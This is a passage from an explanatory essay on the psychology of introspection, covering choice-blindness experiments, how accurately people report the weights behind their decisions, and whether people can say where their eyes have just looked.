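### Jam, tea and moral opinions

In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) used the method in a Swedish supermarket, where they posed as consultants checking the quality of the jam and tea. They asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams by taste and two teas by smell. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different product in each half. Shoppers tried and rated a sample from each of the two jars. For either the jams or the teas, an experimenter secretly turned each jar over while putting it back. The shoppers then named their favourite, sampled from that jar again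 and explained their choice. If the jars had been turned over, this second sample was the product they had not chosen.

Two years later, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg ran a similar experiment on opinions. Shortly before a Swedish general election, people rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed with a series of statements. Some rated broad moral principles, and others rated current issues. The experimenters secretly reversed the meaning of two statements but kept the ratings, so someone who had agreed with a statement seemed to have agreed with its opposite. They then asked people to explain their answers.

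| What people chose or rated | Swaps noticed at once | Swaps noticed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Faces on cards | 13% | At most 26% |
| Jam | 14.4% | 33.3% |
| Tea | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| Moral principles | About a third | About 41% |
| Current moral issues | Nearly half | Slightly more |

The totals for jam and tea include shoppers who said the second sample was stronger, weaker or sweeter but did not realise it was a different product. Without them, the totals fall to about 21%.

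The shoppers found the products easy to tell apart, rating the ease of doing so on a ten-point scale at an average of 7.3 for the jams and 8.0 for the teas. Even so, they noticed fewer than half of the swaps between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or between mango tea and one that smelled of aniseed. Those who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as shoppers who had received what they chose.

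In the opinion study, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement. People missed 31% of the reversals even when they had expressed a strong opinion by rating the statement 1 or 9.

Evidence on financial choices is more limited. Hall and colleagues mention that they also found choice blindness when people chose between monetary gambles, which suggests that it can occur even when the options are easy to describe.

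### What helps people notice

The conditions that raise detection vary between experiments. Shoppers noticed more swaps between the least similar jams and teas than between the most similar ones, but similarity made no difference for the faces on cards. Shoppers also noticed more jam swaps when the gap in their liking for the two jams was larger, but this was not true for tea. Politically active people noticed more reversals on current issues in the 2012 study, but a later study by Strandberg and colleagues did not find this difference.

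Hall and colleagues promised half of their shoppers the chosen product as a gift, expecting this to make them more attentive. For jam, the gift made no difference to how many swaps shoppers noticed. For tea, shoppers expecting the gift noticed fewer swaps, 19.6% compared with 46.3% among the rest. The gift may have made people reluctant to complain, or some of those without a gift may have claimed to notice more than they did.

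Trust in the experimenter seems to strongly affect whether participants notice a swap. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, cite an experiment in which participants noticed far more swaps when the experimenter seemed incompetent or struggled with a staged computer fault. This makes the original result less strange. Photographs do not normally change on their way across a table, so a participant who trusts the experimenter has good evidence for her false belief that the card is the one she pointed to.

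### Noticing without saying so

Moore and Haggard suspected that some participants noticed the swaps but were reluctant to say so. Johansson and colleagues replied that many participants were astonished when they learned about the trick. They also thought it would be odd for people to notice a swap, hide it and then insist that they would have noticed one.

In December 2025, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues published strong evidence for the suspicion in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a screen and swapped eight of the 16 choices each person had to explain. They used no sleight of hand, and participants looked at each picture for five seconds before speaking.

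Participants reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. When the researchers later told them about the swaps and showed them all the pairs, participants picked out 84% of the swaps and wrongly picked only about 3% of the other pairs. The ten people who had reported no swaps during the experiment did as well as everyone else on this memory test, identifying an average of 6.7 swaps out of eight. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight said they had given reasons for the pictures anyway.

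Those eight people knew they were explaining a choice they had not made, so they were not confabulating. They were more like Swati, the imaginary shopper who hears "why?" as a request for a good reason and gives one.

The memory test does not prove that people noticed each swap when it happened. Someone might remember choosing a lake and later explaining a forest, but realize that the pictures were different only after learning about the swaps. However, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changed pictures before the researchers told them about the swaps. People's pupils also widened after swaps, whether or not they reported the change, although pupils might react to a change the person is unaware of.

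Fewer of the missed swaps in the card experiment were probably noticed but not mentioned. Its interviewers also began with an open question about whether anything had seemed odd, and that question would have added only one detection. For unreported noticing to explain the difference between the experiments, participants in Lund would have had to be much more secretive than those in Germany. The longer viewing time and larger number of swaps in the German experiment seem a likelier explanation.

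Another way to address reluctance to report a swap is to tell people to look for swaps. In a doctoral thesis from Lund, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) found that people told to detect swaps still missed some, which politeness cannot easily explain. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most of their own participants would have caught the swaps immediately if this had been their task.

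### What a missed swap shows about reasons

Suppose a participant points to a picture of a blonde woman, receives a picture of a dark-haired woman and says, "I chose her for her dark hair." Her explanation is wrong because she has lost track of which face she chose. She might have accurately explained why she chose the blonde woman if someone had asked her.

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers knew which stockings they had picked and were apparently wrong only about why. The swap experiments show directly that people can be wrong about what they chose, but they do not measure how often people who know what they chose are wrong about why they chose it.

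The experiments show that people can give a sincere and detailed reason for a choice they never made, so having a reason ready is weak evidence that it caused the choice. People did not immediately notice 87% of the card swaps, but that figure does not measure how often ordinary explanations are wrong.

The participant may also have changed her mind. The philosopher Dominic Lopes has suggested that believing she chose the dark-haired woman may lead her to prefer that face. If so, she is right about what she prefers now and is mistaken only in thinking she preferred it all along.

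People's later behaviour gives this reading some support. In a follow-up experiment, participants who chose again between the same faces tended to pick the one they had received in the swap. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that people who accepted a reversed political answer shifted their attitudes towards it, and the shift was still there a week later. It was larger among people who had explained the answer than among those who had only acknowledged it. Giving reasons seems to have strengthened the new opinion, which would be surprising if people were only making conversation about what the experimenter showed them.

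If the participant's preference had changed, she would be right about her present taste, but her explanation would still be false, because "I chose her for her dark hair" describes a choice she made a moment earlier, when she chose someone else.

Weak preferences could also explain some missed swaps. Moore and Haggard pointed out that choosing between strangers' faces is unimportant, and one of Grassi and colleagues' participants called a choice "a 50:50 decision". Someone who hardly cares which picture she gets has little reason to object to the wrong one. This explanation works less well for people who gave a moral statement the strongest possible rating and then defended its opposite.

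### Where the explanations come from

If people can lose track of a choice this easily, they must work out what they chose some other way. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) tested whether people use the movement they make when choosing. Eighty participants saw pairs of faces on a screen. Pictures of card backs then covered the faces, and participants moved a cursor to where their preferred face had been.

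When the experimenters switched the faces but did not alter the cursor's movement, participants accepted the wrong face 77% of the time. In other trials, the program forced the cursor to the wrong side but showed the face the participant wanted. Participants rejected that face 59% of the time, pressing a button to indicate that they preferred the other one, and they were very confident about it. They seem to have relied more on where the cursor went than on the face in front of them.

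When participants chose again later, they were about 2.6 times less likely to pick a favourite they had rejected in this way. Vogel and colleagues found no clear change in preference after ordinary swaps, so a missed swap may not always change someone's mind.

Rebouillat and colleagues tried to measure a choice in the brain before giving people false information about it. They showed 30 people overlapping images of a face and a spiral and asked them to concentrate on whichever they liked. A computer used electrical signals from the scalp to infer which image each person was attending to. The screen then showed the computer's answer or, in a quarter of trials, the opposite. Participants, who knew the display was sometimes false, reported afterwards which image they had attended to and how sure they were.

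This experiment is especially relevant because participants reported their focus of attention, which Nisbett and Wilson had listed among the things a person knows better than an observer. Yet their reports matched the computer's reading 71% of the time after a true display and only 57% after a false one.

The computer also made mistakes. It was right in about 78% of training trials, where participants attended to an image chosen for them, so a person with perfect knowledge of her own attention would have matched it only about 78% of the time. But that rate would have been the same whichever answer appeared on the screen. The experimenters had decided in advance which displays would be false, so the computer's mistakes cannot explain the gap of 14 percentage points, and the display must have influenced what people said about their own attention.

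However, people's reports matched the computer's reading more often when the brain signal strongly favoured one image, so they were not simply repeating what the screen showed. Rebouillat and colleagues concluded that people combine internal evidence with outside cues and rely more on the cues when the internal evidence is weak.

After a false display, confident reports matched the computer's reading less often than unconfident ones did (46% against 66%). After a true display, they matched it more often (80% against 58%). Some of the confident "errors" may have been correct, though. If the computer had misread someone's attention, the "false" display named the image she was attending to, and her agreement with it counted as an error.

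Vogel also scanned people's brains while they explained choices they had not made. Several of the active areas are also used to work out what others are thinking, and Vogel concluded that we interpret ourselves much as we interpret other people. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people judge which reasons are plausible. But a participant explaining why she chose a face she had in fact rejected has no memory of choosing it, so she can do little but interpret. The scans cannot show that she would also interpret when explaining a choice she really made.

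## When do people describe their own decisions accurately?

People describe their decisions most accurately when they have chosen many times between options whose features they could see, and a researcher then asks them about those features. In one large experiment of this kind, the importance people said they had given to each feature of a rented home correlated at 0.80 with the weight it had in their choices. Most earlier researchers who made such comparisons had concluded that people knew little about how they weighted features.

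### Recovering weights from choices

Suppose the woman looking for a flat cares about the kitchen, the size and a low rent. A researcher scores every flat from 0 to 1 on each attribute and assumes that she values a flat at the weighted sum of its scores:

V = w₁ × kitchen + w₂ × size + w₃ × low rent

Here w₁, w₂ and w₃ are her attribute weights. She should usually choose the flat with the higher value, but people waver and make slips, so the researcher works with probabilities. For a choice between flats A and B, a common formula is

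P(she chooses A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where β measures how consistently she follows her values. At β = 0 she chooses at random.

Suppose flat A scores 0.9 for its kitchen, 0.4 for size and 0.3 for low rent, while flat B scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. If her weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, then A is worth 0.95 to her and B is worth 0.76. With β = 5, she would choose A 72% of the time. If her weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8, then B is worth more (0.88 against 0.68), and she would choose A only 27% of the time. She is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to choose A under the first set of weights as under the second.

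One choice can't reveal her weights, because many other sets of weights also favour A. After a hundred varied pairs, far fewer sets make her whole record of choices likely, and a computer can search for the one that fits best. This works only if the attributes vary separately. If every flat with a splendid kitchen were also large, no number of choices would show whether she wanted the kitchen or the space.

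The researcher then asks her how much each attribute counted and compares her answers with the fitted weights.

| | Kitchen | Size | Low rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weight | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reported weight | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The two rows correlate at 0.76 and differ by 0.17 on average. She is right that the kitchen counted most, but she thinks size mattered more than rent, when it mattered less. With only three attributes, a single answer has a large effect on the correlation. If she had said 0.3 for size, the correlation would have been 0.93.

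### Judges and their policies

By the late 1960s, psychologists were comparing people's judgements with their own accounts of how they made them, often with professionals. A stockbroker or doctor would judge a long series of cases, each described by several cues. The researchers used the judgements to fit a weight for each cue, and called these weights the judge's policy. The judge then rated the importance of the cues, for example by dividing 100 points among them.

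Studies usually found that people had poor insight into their own judgments. They tended to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate that of major ones. In a 1972 study that Newell and Shanks describe, the weights that 13 stockbrokers said they gave to eight cues correlated at only 0.34 with the weights fitted to their judgments. Each cue was the most important one according to at least one broker.

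Reilly and Doherty tried a different test in a short 1989 paper and a longer one, *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). They showed people an array of policies and asked them to pick out their own. People did this far better than chance, and Reilly and Doherty described an "astonishing degree of insight".

Harries and colleagues repeated the test with 32 British family doctors in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000). The doctors had made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 cues, and had rated the importance of each cue. Ten months later, the researchers showed each doctor 12 bar charts of policies fitted to doctors' decisions, including the doctor's own, and asked which three seemed closest to their own policy. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.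 With charts of the importance ratings, they did so 50% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect recognition, these scores are 0.31 and 0.33. The result for fitted policies is more impressive because the doctors had not produced those numbers and so could not have remembered them.

People can recognise their own decision policy more easily than they can state it. A doctor who knows that she pays unusual attention to cholesterol can pick out the chart of her own policy without being able to say how much weight she gives cholesterol. In Reilly and Doherty's studies, the ordinary correlations between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their judgements were still poor to moderate, and the fitted weights predicted new judgements better than the stated weights did for almost everyone.

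Some of that gap may come from the way researchers fit the weights. Harries and colleagues give the example of a doctor who treats being overweight and having high blood pressure as interchangeable signs, since they usually occur together. Researchers prefer to invent patients in whom the two vary separately, because the weights are then easier to estimate. If the doctor relies on one sign for some of these patients and the other for the rest, each will get only a moderate fitted weight, although she says both are very important. Reilly and Doherty did find higher correlations when the cues occurred together as they do in life.

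*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) points out that researchers have to reconstruct a judge's policy twice, once from her judgements and once from her description of it. A mistake in either reconstruction can make her seem not to know how she makes her judgements.

People described their decisions more accurately when researchers questioned them more carefully. Newell and Shanks cite an experiment by Lagnado and colleagues (2006), who asked people to rate their reliance on each cue after every prediction instead of once at the end. These ratings correlated strongly with the weights fitted to their predictions, and making the ratings did not change how accurate the predictions were. Ikomi and Guion (2000) interviewed 19 flight instructors in detail about how they made their judgements. For 12 of the 19, the policy the instructor described predicted the judgements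 better than the fitted weights did.

### A hundred choices between homes or films

The strongest evidence that people can know how they weigh the attributes of their options comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In three studies, 723 people made choices and described how they had made them. In two more, 421 observers tried to work out how some of those people had chosen.

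Each chooser saw 100 pairs of homes or films, with a table listing nine attributes of each option. For homes, these included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. People had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The homes were imaginary, but the films were real, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they chose. The researchers told everyone at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say that they would have to report on it.

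Afterwards, people rated how much each attribute had counted. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts:

- deciding on a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about
- noting which option was better on each attribute and ignoring by how much.

People can combine these shortcuts or use none of them, which gives six methods. Morris and colleagues fitted all six to each person's choices and found that only 40% of the participants used the full weighted sum, which earlier researchers had assumed everyone used.

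| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of choosers | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Counting only each person's top three attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Choosers who named the right method (chance 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

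The third row matters because about half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute. They could score close to 1 just by naming it, which most of them did. Removing these people lowered the average only slightly. People might also have had a high correlation just by knowing which attributes they had ignored, so the researchers reran the analysis without attributes that a person had given a weight near zero. The correlations were then 0.75, 0.80 and 0.51.

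People did less well at naming their method. Most named the wrong one, even allowing for errors in the fitting procedure. Their normalised scores are 0.22, 0.23 and 0.36 if the ceiling is set at 100%. The true ceiling is probably lower, because the procedure identified the right shortcuts for only about 80 to 90% of simulated choosers.

Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, which only three of them made. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. The experts did much better on the choice of method, predicting that 36% of people would get it right.

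### Did the choosers know something that observers did not?

Each observer watched all 100 choices of one chooser, pressed the same buttons and earned a bonus for describing the chooser's process accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, or about 0.63 and 0.32. Choosers were also 24–35% more likely than observers to name the right method.

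These observers are a much tougher comparison than the ones in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, who answered only general questions. A chooser who only looked back over her choices, or relied on common beliefs about what people want in a home, should have done no better than someone who had watched her and held the same beliefs. The choosers must have had another source of information.

That source may have been what people already knew about themselves rather than introspection. A woman who has lived in a tiny flat may know that she can't stand small homes, so she could report that size mattered a lot to her without noticing anything about how she made these particular choices. Morris and colleagues reasoned that if such knowledge explained the results, people with more experience of choosing homes or films would report more accurately, and observers who resembled their chooser in traits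 such as age and background would guess better. They found neither pattern, which they think counts against the explanation but does not rule it out. To test it further, they suggest changing how people choose by some means that nobody could predict, such as a subtle visual cue, and checking whether people's reports change to match.

Some choosers may have remembered a rule. Someone who decides early to take the home with the least traffic has that rule in mind for the next ninety pairs and can easily repeat it afterwards. This would be accurate self-knowledge of a kind that observers lack, and Ericsson and Simon's model predicts it, because the rule would have passed through short-term memory many times. But it would tell us little about choices made without a rule. The instruction to watch how they were choosing may have encouraged people to form a rule. Since everyone received that instruction,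 we can't tell how much it helped.

The design also limits what the experiment can show about privileged access. The fitted weights come from an outsider's analysis of the same choices that the observers saw. Because those weights are the standard for judging a chooser's report, she can be more accurate than the human observers but not more accurate than the analysis. The experiment therefore can't test whether her report meets Song and colleagues' stricter standard for introspection.

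Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is noise, since each person's correlation is based on only nine attributes. None of the traits the researchers measured predicted who would be accurate, including reasoning ability and how introspective people thought they were.

The researchers also excluded about a fifth of the 900 people they recruited as choosers. Most of the exclusion criteria were signs of carelessness or misunderstanding, such as failing comprehension questions, but one was giving incoherent answers about which way an attribute had influenced them. Excluding people for incoherent answers probably raised average accuracy a little.

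### Lower correlations from a similar task

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, used a shorter task, which *Worth the Weight* later gave to language models. People made 14 choices, each between three homes with six attributes, and then said what percentage of their decision had depended on each attribute. These stated weights correlated at about 0.54 with the weights fitted to their choices. In a second study, 825 people chose between homes, jobs, colleges or dating partners, and the average correlation was between 0.48 and 0.51 for all four types of choice.

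This is much lower than 0.80, but even people with perfect self-knowledge would have scored only 0.59 to 0.65. Cash and Oppenheimer found this limit by simulation. A computer took each participant's stated weights, made 14 choices that followed them exactly, and estimated the weights again from those choices. The limit is the correlation between the stated and estimated weights. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect self-knowledge, the real participants therefore scored somewhere between 0.74 and 0.86.

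Self-knowledge looked somewhat weaker in a study of school choice by the same researchers. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), Cash and Oppenheimer found a correlation of 0.52 in a mixed group of adults and 0.54 among parents of teenagers, so having a child of high-school age gave no clear advantage. The simulated ceilings were 0.79 and 0.77, which gives normalised scores of 0.66 and 0.70. They concluded that participants "did not know" how much weight they had placed on the schools' attributes, which seems too strong for people who reached about two-thirds of the attainable score. But participants' errors could have affected their choices. Across the paper's four studies, their stated weights would have led to a different school from their fitted weights in 16–21% of choices.

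Morris and colleagues measured whether each person had ranked and spaced her own nine weights correctly. Cash and Oppenheimer's correlations instead measure, for one attribute at a time, whether the people who claimed to care most about it gave it more weight than other people did. Suppose everyone cares a great deal about the mortgage and very little about the size of the garden. Anyone who knows this about people in general can score well on the first measure, but scoring well on the second requires knowing how she differs from everyone else. A correlation of 0.5 on the second measure is therefore evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's view that accurate reports come only from shared theories, although people could still have worked out their weights by remembering their choices.

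When 239 people repeated the home-buying task a day or two later, their stated weights on the two occasions correlated at 0.76 on average, while the weights fitted to their choices correlated at only 0.47. Simulations suggested that much of this instability came from people applying their preferences inconsistently. A woman might describe quite well what she generally wants in a home but not follow it closely in 14 quick choices. Her report would still be wrong about those choices, which the researchers had asked her to describe, but it might be a better guide than the choices to which home she would like.

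### Four criteria for testing awareness

Newell and Shanks argue that researchers have often mistaken a poor test of awareness for a lack of awareness. They propose four criteria for a good test:

- **Reliability:** factors that don't affect the decision, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should not affect the report.
- **Relevance:** the researcher should ask only about information that bears on the decision.
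- **Immediacy:** the researcher should ask during the decision, if this does not disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards.
- **Sensitivity:** people should have the best conditions for remembering, such as seeing the same cues that they saw when deciding.

Perhaps the most serious objection in the commentaries published with Shanks and Newell's article comes from Ogilvie and Carruthers, who point out that people might put together an accurate report after the decision. The report could then meet all four criteria without describing anything that was conscious, or that had any effect, when the person chose. In their reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell accept that this is hard to rule out. They suggest testing whether people's reports predict their choices better than their emotional reactions do.

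Evans, Dijksterhuis and colleagues, and Hassin and Milyavsky all question why a decision should be presumed conscious until proven otherwise. The presumption matters because a determined critic can find fault with almost any question that people fail to answer correctly. Shanks and Newell reply that there is no agreed case of an unreportable mental state causing behaviour. However, they concede that some experiments cited by McLaren and colleagues are "impressive evidence for unconscious influences". In those experiments, people who could state the rule for sorting things into categories behaved very differently from people who could not.

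The relevance criterion is also open to dispute, because researchers have to decide which causes count. Newell and Shanks imagine someone who orders spinach because she believes it is healthy, as her mother told her when she was a child. They hold that she knows why she ordered it even if she has forgotten her mother's advice. Her answer describes what she was thinking but, as with the stockings, leaves out something that could have changed her choice.

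### Why the classic results look so different

The criteria explain some of the difference between these results and Nisbett and Wilson's. Sensitivity probably matters most. Morris and colleagues' participants saw a list of the attributes when they chose and again when they reported, whereas the stocking shoppers first had to answer an open question about their reasons. Asking directly also made a difference in the word-pair study.

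The tests also differ in relevance, because the nine attributes were the only useful information that people had about the homes, while position may have affected the shoppers' choices only indirectly. They differ in reliability too, because a shopper might look foolish for choosing by position, but a person choosing a home wouldn't look foolish for caring about the kitchen.

Immediacy doesn't help to explain the difference, since the shoppers answered at once and Morris and colleagues' participants only after 100 choices.

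The criteria also leave out how much evidence people had about what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson's participants often saw only one version of the situation, as Smith and Miller objected. But someone picking one home from each of 100 pairs sees the kitchen, size and traffic change every few seconds, and can notice which changes alter her choice.

People may also know less about influences they would not regard as reasons. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (2025), tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases. One was anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. Another was the halo effect, in which a general liking for a person raises ratings of that person's separate qualities, as with Nisbett and Wilson's college teacher. When asked directly whether and how each bias had affected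 them, people gave answers that correlated with the measured effects at between 0.3 and 0.45. They were therefore somewhat aware of influences that Nisbett and Wilson might have expected them to miss, but apparently less aware than they were of the influence of homes' attributes.

Most decisions outside the laboratory fall somewhere between these cases. Someone choosing a flat can compare kitchens and rents, but may also be influenced by a smell, a pushy estate agent or the order of viewings, which nobody sets out in a table. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of an attribute's influence when the attribute is presented less explicitly.

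## Can people say where they have just looked?

People can say roughly where they have just looked, but not exactly. They usually know what they were searching for and which objects they noticed, and they remember something about the order of their search. When they have to mark exactly where their eyes stopped, they do only a little better than chance, even if they answer within seconds.

Researchers can check reports about where people have just looked more directly than reports about reasons, because an eye tracker records each look as it happens.

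### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker uses a camera to work out where a person's eye is pointing, often hundreds of times a second. Software splits the recording into fixations, which last about a fifth of a second during a search, and saccades, the fast jumps between them. Researchers measure distances on the screen in degrees of visual angle. For someone sitting 70 cm away, one degree covers about 1.2 cm.

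Gaze and attention usually move together because people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. A person who notices something interesting at the edge of a picture normally has to look at it to see what it is. People sometimes attend to something without moving their eyes to it, which psychologists call covert attention.

People can also look at something without taking it in. In an experiment published in 2000, people watched pictures for changes that were hard to notice. They missed a change more than 40% of the time even when their eyes were within one degree of it. In 2006, Memmert tested viewers with a well-known film in which a person in a gorilla suit walks through a ball game. Whether viewers noticed the gorilla did not depend on whether they had looked at it.

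### Searching for a red T

In *Subjective report of eye fixations during serial search*, Marti, Bayet and Dehaene (2015) tracked people's eyes as they looked for a red T among green Ts, green Ls and red Ls. Each display had 4, 12 or 20 letters, and half contained the red T. Participants pressed a button to say whether it was there. The same letters then reappeared, and participants clicked everywhere they thought their eyes had stopped. They could erase their clicks and start again. The researchers analysed data from 11 people.

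A participant could produce plausible clicks without remembering any eye movements. She could search the letters again in her usual way and click as she went, or she could remember only that the search had taken a long time and add more clicks. To rule out these possibilities, Marti and colleagues showed each display twice, at least five trials apart, without telling participants. A person's eyes rarely take exactly the same path twice, so if she remembers her eye movements, her clicks should fit the search she has just finished better than her other search of the same letters.

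A computer paired each fixation with the nearest click and counted the fixation as reported if the click was close enough. The maximum distance varied between participants and averaged 3.65 degrees, or about 4.5 cm on the screen.

| Search compared with the clicks | Fixations with a matching click | Correlation between the order of clicks and the order of fixations |
|---|---|---|
| The search just finished | 55% | 0.63 |
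| The other search of the same display | 53% | 0.11 |
| A random search with as many letters | 22% | – |

People seem to remember a good deal about where they looked only when the baseline is the random searches. With the ceiling at 100%, their normalised score is 0.42 against that baseline, but 0.04 against the other search of the same display. People mostly clicked on places they would have looked at in any search of those letters. Someone who saw where the red letters were, but had no memory of this search, could have done almost as well.

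The measure of location may also have been too coarse to detect what people remembered. Two searches of the same letters visit many of the same places, and a limit of 4.5 cm hides small differences between them. So the gap of two percentage points doesn't prove that people had no memory of where they had looked.

The order of the clicks is better evidence of memory, because it matched the order of fixations in the search just finished much more closely than in the other search of the same letters. These correlations come only from trials in which three to seven fixations had a matching click, a little over a third of the total, so they describe trials where people's reports were reasonably complete. When people searched the same letters twice, they also tended to click more times for the search in which they had made more fixations, even after the researchers allowed for how long each search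 took.

People missed 42% of their fixations in searches with one to three fixations and 55% in searches with seven or more. Limited memory could explain the increase, but it less convincingly explains why people missed so many in the shortest searches. The missed fixations were less often on red letters, lay further from any letter and came with sharper changes of direction. Marti and colleagues suggest that some were automatic movements people never consciously planned, and that people had forgotten others. It is hard to tell these apart by asking people afterwards.

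### Reports of looks that never happened

About 31% of the clicks matched no fixation. Marti and colleagues found evidence that some of these false reports described something real, although the reports look like confabulation because people were apparently sincere in reporting eye movements they had not made.

Searches took longer when people made more false reports. Each correctly reported fixation added about 204 ms to the search time, and each false report added about 137 ms. If people had chosen the falsely reported places at random after the search, the number of false reports should have been unrelated to search time.

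People might still have added clicks because they remembered a search as slow. The researchers therefore examined the correctly reported fixations just before or after a false report. These lasted 206 ms on average, compared with 182 ms for other correctly reported fixations. One explanation is that the person's attention moved to another letter while her eyes stayed where they were, and she then remembered checking that letter and assumed that she had looked straight at it.

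This probably explains only some of the false reports. If each one reflected a 137 ms shift of attention during the fixation before or after it, those neighbouring fixations should have been about 70 ms longer on average, but they were only 24 ms longer. Marti and colleagues call their interpretation speculative and accept that some false reports may have been plain errors.

They also mention an earlier experiment by Zelinsky and colleagues in which people searched for an object with almost no eye movement but reported a strong impression that their eyes had moved.

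The positions of the clicks also suggest that people remembered which letters they had checked but didn't know that their eyes had often stopped short of them. People's eyes typically stopped 2.45 degrees from the nearest letter, but their clicks were only 1.30 degrees away. Their eyes also stayed closer to the centre of the screen than their clicks did.

### Twelve clicks on a crowded picture

People are worse at saying where they have looked in crowded pictures than among letters on a plain background. In *You think you know where you looked?*, Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe (2016) tested people's memory of their own eye movements in natural and artificial scenes. Participants looked for changes in one experiment and searched in the other. The researchers concluded that people are "surprisingly bad" at knowing where they have looked.

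The same three researchers and Ellen Kok then tested whether people would do better if they could see their own gaze during the search (Kok, Aizenman and colleagues, 2017, *Even if I showed you where you looked*). Seventeen people had three seconds to search for objects in *Where's Waldo?* pictures full of tiny figures. In a third of the trials, they then had to click on twelve places where they thought they had just looked.

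The researchers drew circles around the real fixations and around the clicks, and measured how much the two sets of circles overlapped. The average overlap was 26%. Chance would have produced 21%, and the ceiling was 66%. The normalised score, which puts chance at 0 and the ceiling at 1, is therefore

(26 − 21) ÷ (66 − 21) = 5 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.11

Most of the 26% overlap would have occurred by chance, so it doesn't show that people remembered about a quarter of what they had looked at. Their overlap was only about a ninth (0.11) of the way from chance to the best possible score. Small errors in the chance level would change this fraction somewhat, to 0.13 if chance were 20% or 0.09 if it were 22%.

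In half of the trials, a bright spotlight 7.5 degrees wide followed the person's gaze, and the rest of the picture was dimmer. The overlap rose to 28%. With the same chance level and ceiling, that gives

(28 − 21) ÷ (66 − 21) = 7 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.16

The spotlight showed people where they were looking throughout the search, but it barely helped them say where they had looked. They may have ignored it because they were busy looking for the object, or noticed it and forgotten where it went. Both explanations fit Ericsson and Simon's model, which predicts that people can report only what they attended to and still remember.

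The task may have lowered the scores. Twelve places are hard to remember, and someone who clearly remembered three of them still had to click on nine more. Kok and colleagues' result is good evidence that people can't reproduce a whole search, but participants may have known more about a few of the places than the overlap suggests.

### Telling one's own gaze from someone else's

The British doctors could often pick out their own prescribing policies from a set of charts, but people are much worse at recognising their own gaze.

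Foulsham and Kingstone (2013), in *Where have eye been?*, showed students 48 photographs for two and a half seconds each and told them to remember the pictures. About ten minutes later, the students saw each photograph twice, side by side, with different sets of dots marking fixations, and had to choose the set that marked their own. The students didn't know this test was coming, so they couldn't have prepared by moving their eyes in a memorable way.

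The researchers used a different comparison with each of three groups:

- **Random places:** students did best here. People tend to look at objects and near the centre of a picture, so random dots often look wrong.
- **The student's own fixations on another photograph:** students did slightly worse, but still clearly better than chance. These dots followed a natural pattern but often missed the objects in the picture.
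- **Another person's fixations on the same photograph:** students did worst here, because both sets of dots fell on sensible places.

Only the last comparison comes close to testing whether people know their own gaze. In *People are unable to recognize or report on their own eye movements*, Clarke, Mahon and colleagues (2017) found that the students chose correctly about 55% of the time. This is a normalised score of 0.10, where 0 is chance (50%) and 1 is the ceiling (100%). The group had only 15 students, and many thought they were guessing.

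Even this small success may not have come from remembering eye movements. Foulsham and Kingstone point out that a student might remember seeing a refrigerator and infer that she had looked at it. She would then correctly choose the picture with a dot on the refrigerator, but from her memory of the object rather than of where she had looked.

Clarke and colleagues ran three experiments to separate memory of eye movements from inferences of this kind. In the first, people searched 28 crowded *Where's Wally?* pictures, the British version of the Waldo books. A recorded voice told them what to find. In one picture, for example, some people looked for a sphinx and others for a man holding a red vase. Some descriptions of the man mentioned the sphinx as a landmark.

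After searching all 28 pictures, participants saw each one again with two lines drawn over it, one tracing their own gaze and the other the previous participant's. When both people had been looking for the same thing, participants did no better than chance at picking their own line, even if the two people had heard different descriptions of it. When one person had been looking for the landmark and the other for the target, participants were right 64–77% of the time, depending on the description.

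Participants could answer correctly in those cases by remembering what they had been looking for. A participant who knows she had to find the sphinx can choose the line that ends there. The lines were also less alike when the two people had different targets, which would help anyone who remembered her eye movements. But participants often chose the wrong line even when the two lines looked very different, and Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that participants were mainly inferring the answer from their goal.

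The delay of several minutes can't explain all of these failures. In another of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, 28 people moved their eyes to a cross and, half a second later, saw an animated replay of either their own eye movement or someone else's. In half of the trials, the cross jumped while their eyes were moving. People rarely notice such jumps, but their eyes quickly correct for them, so the replay could contain a distinctive second movement.

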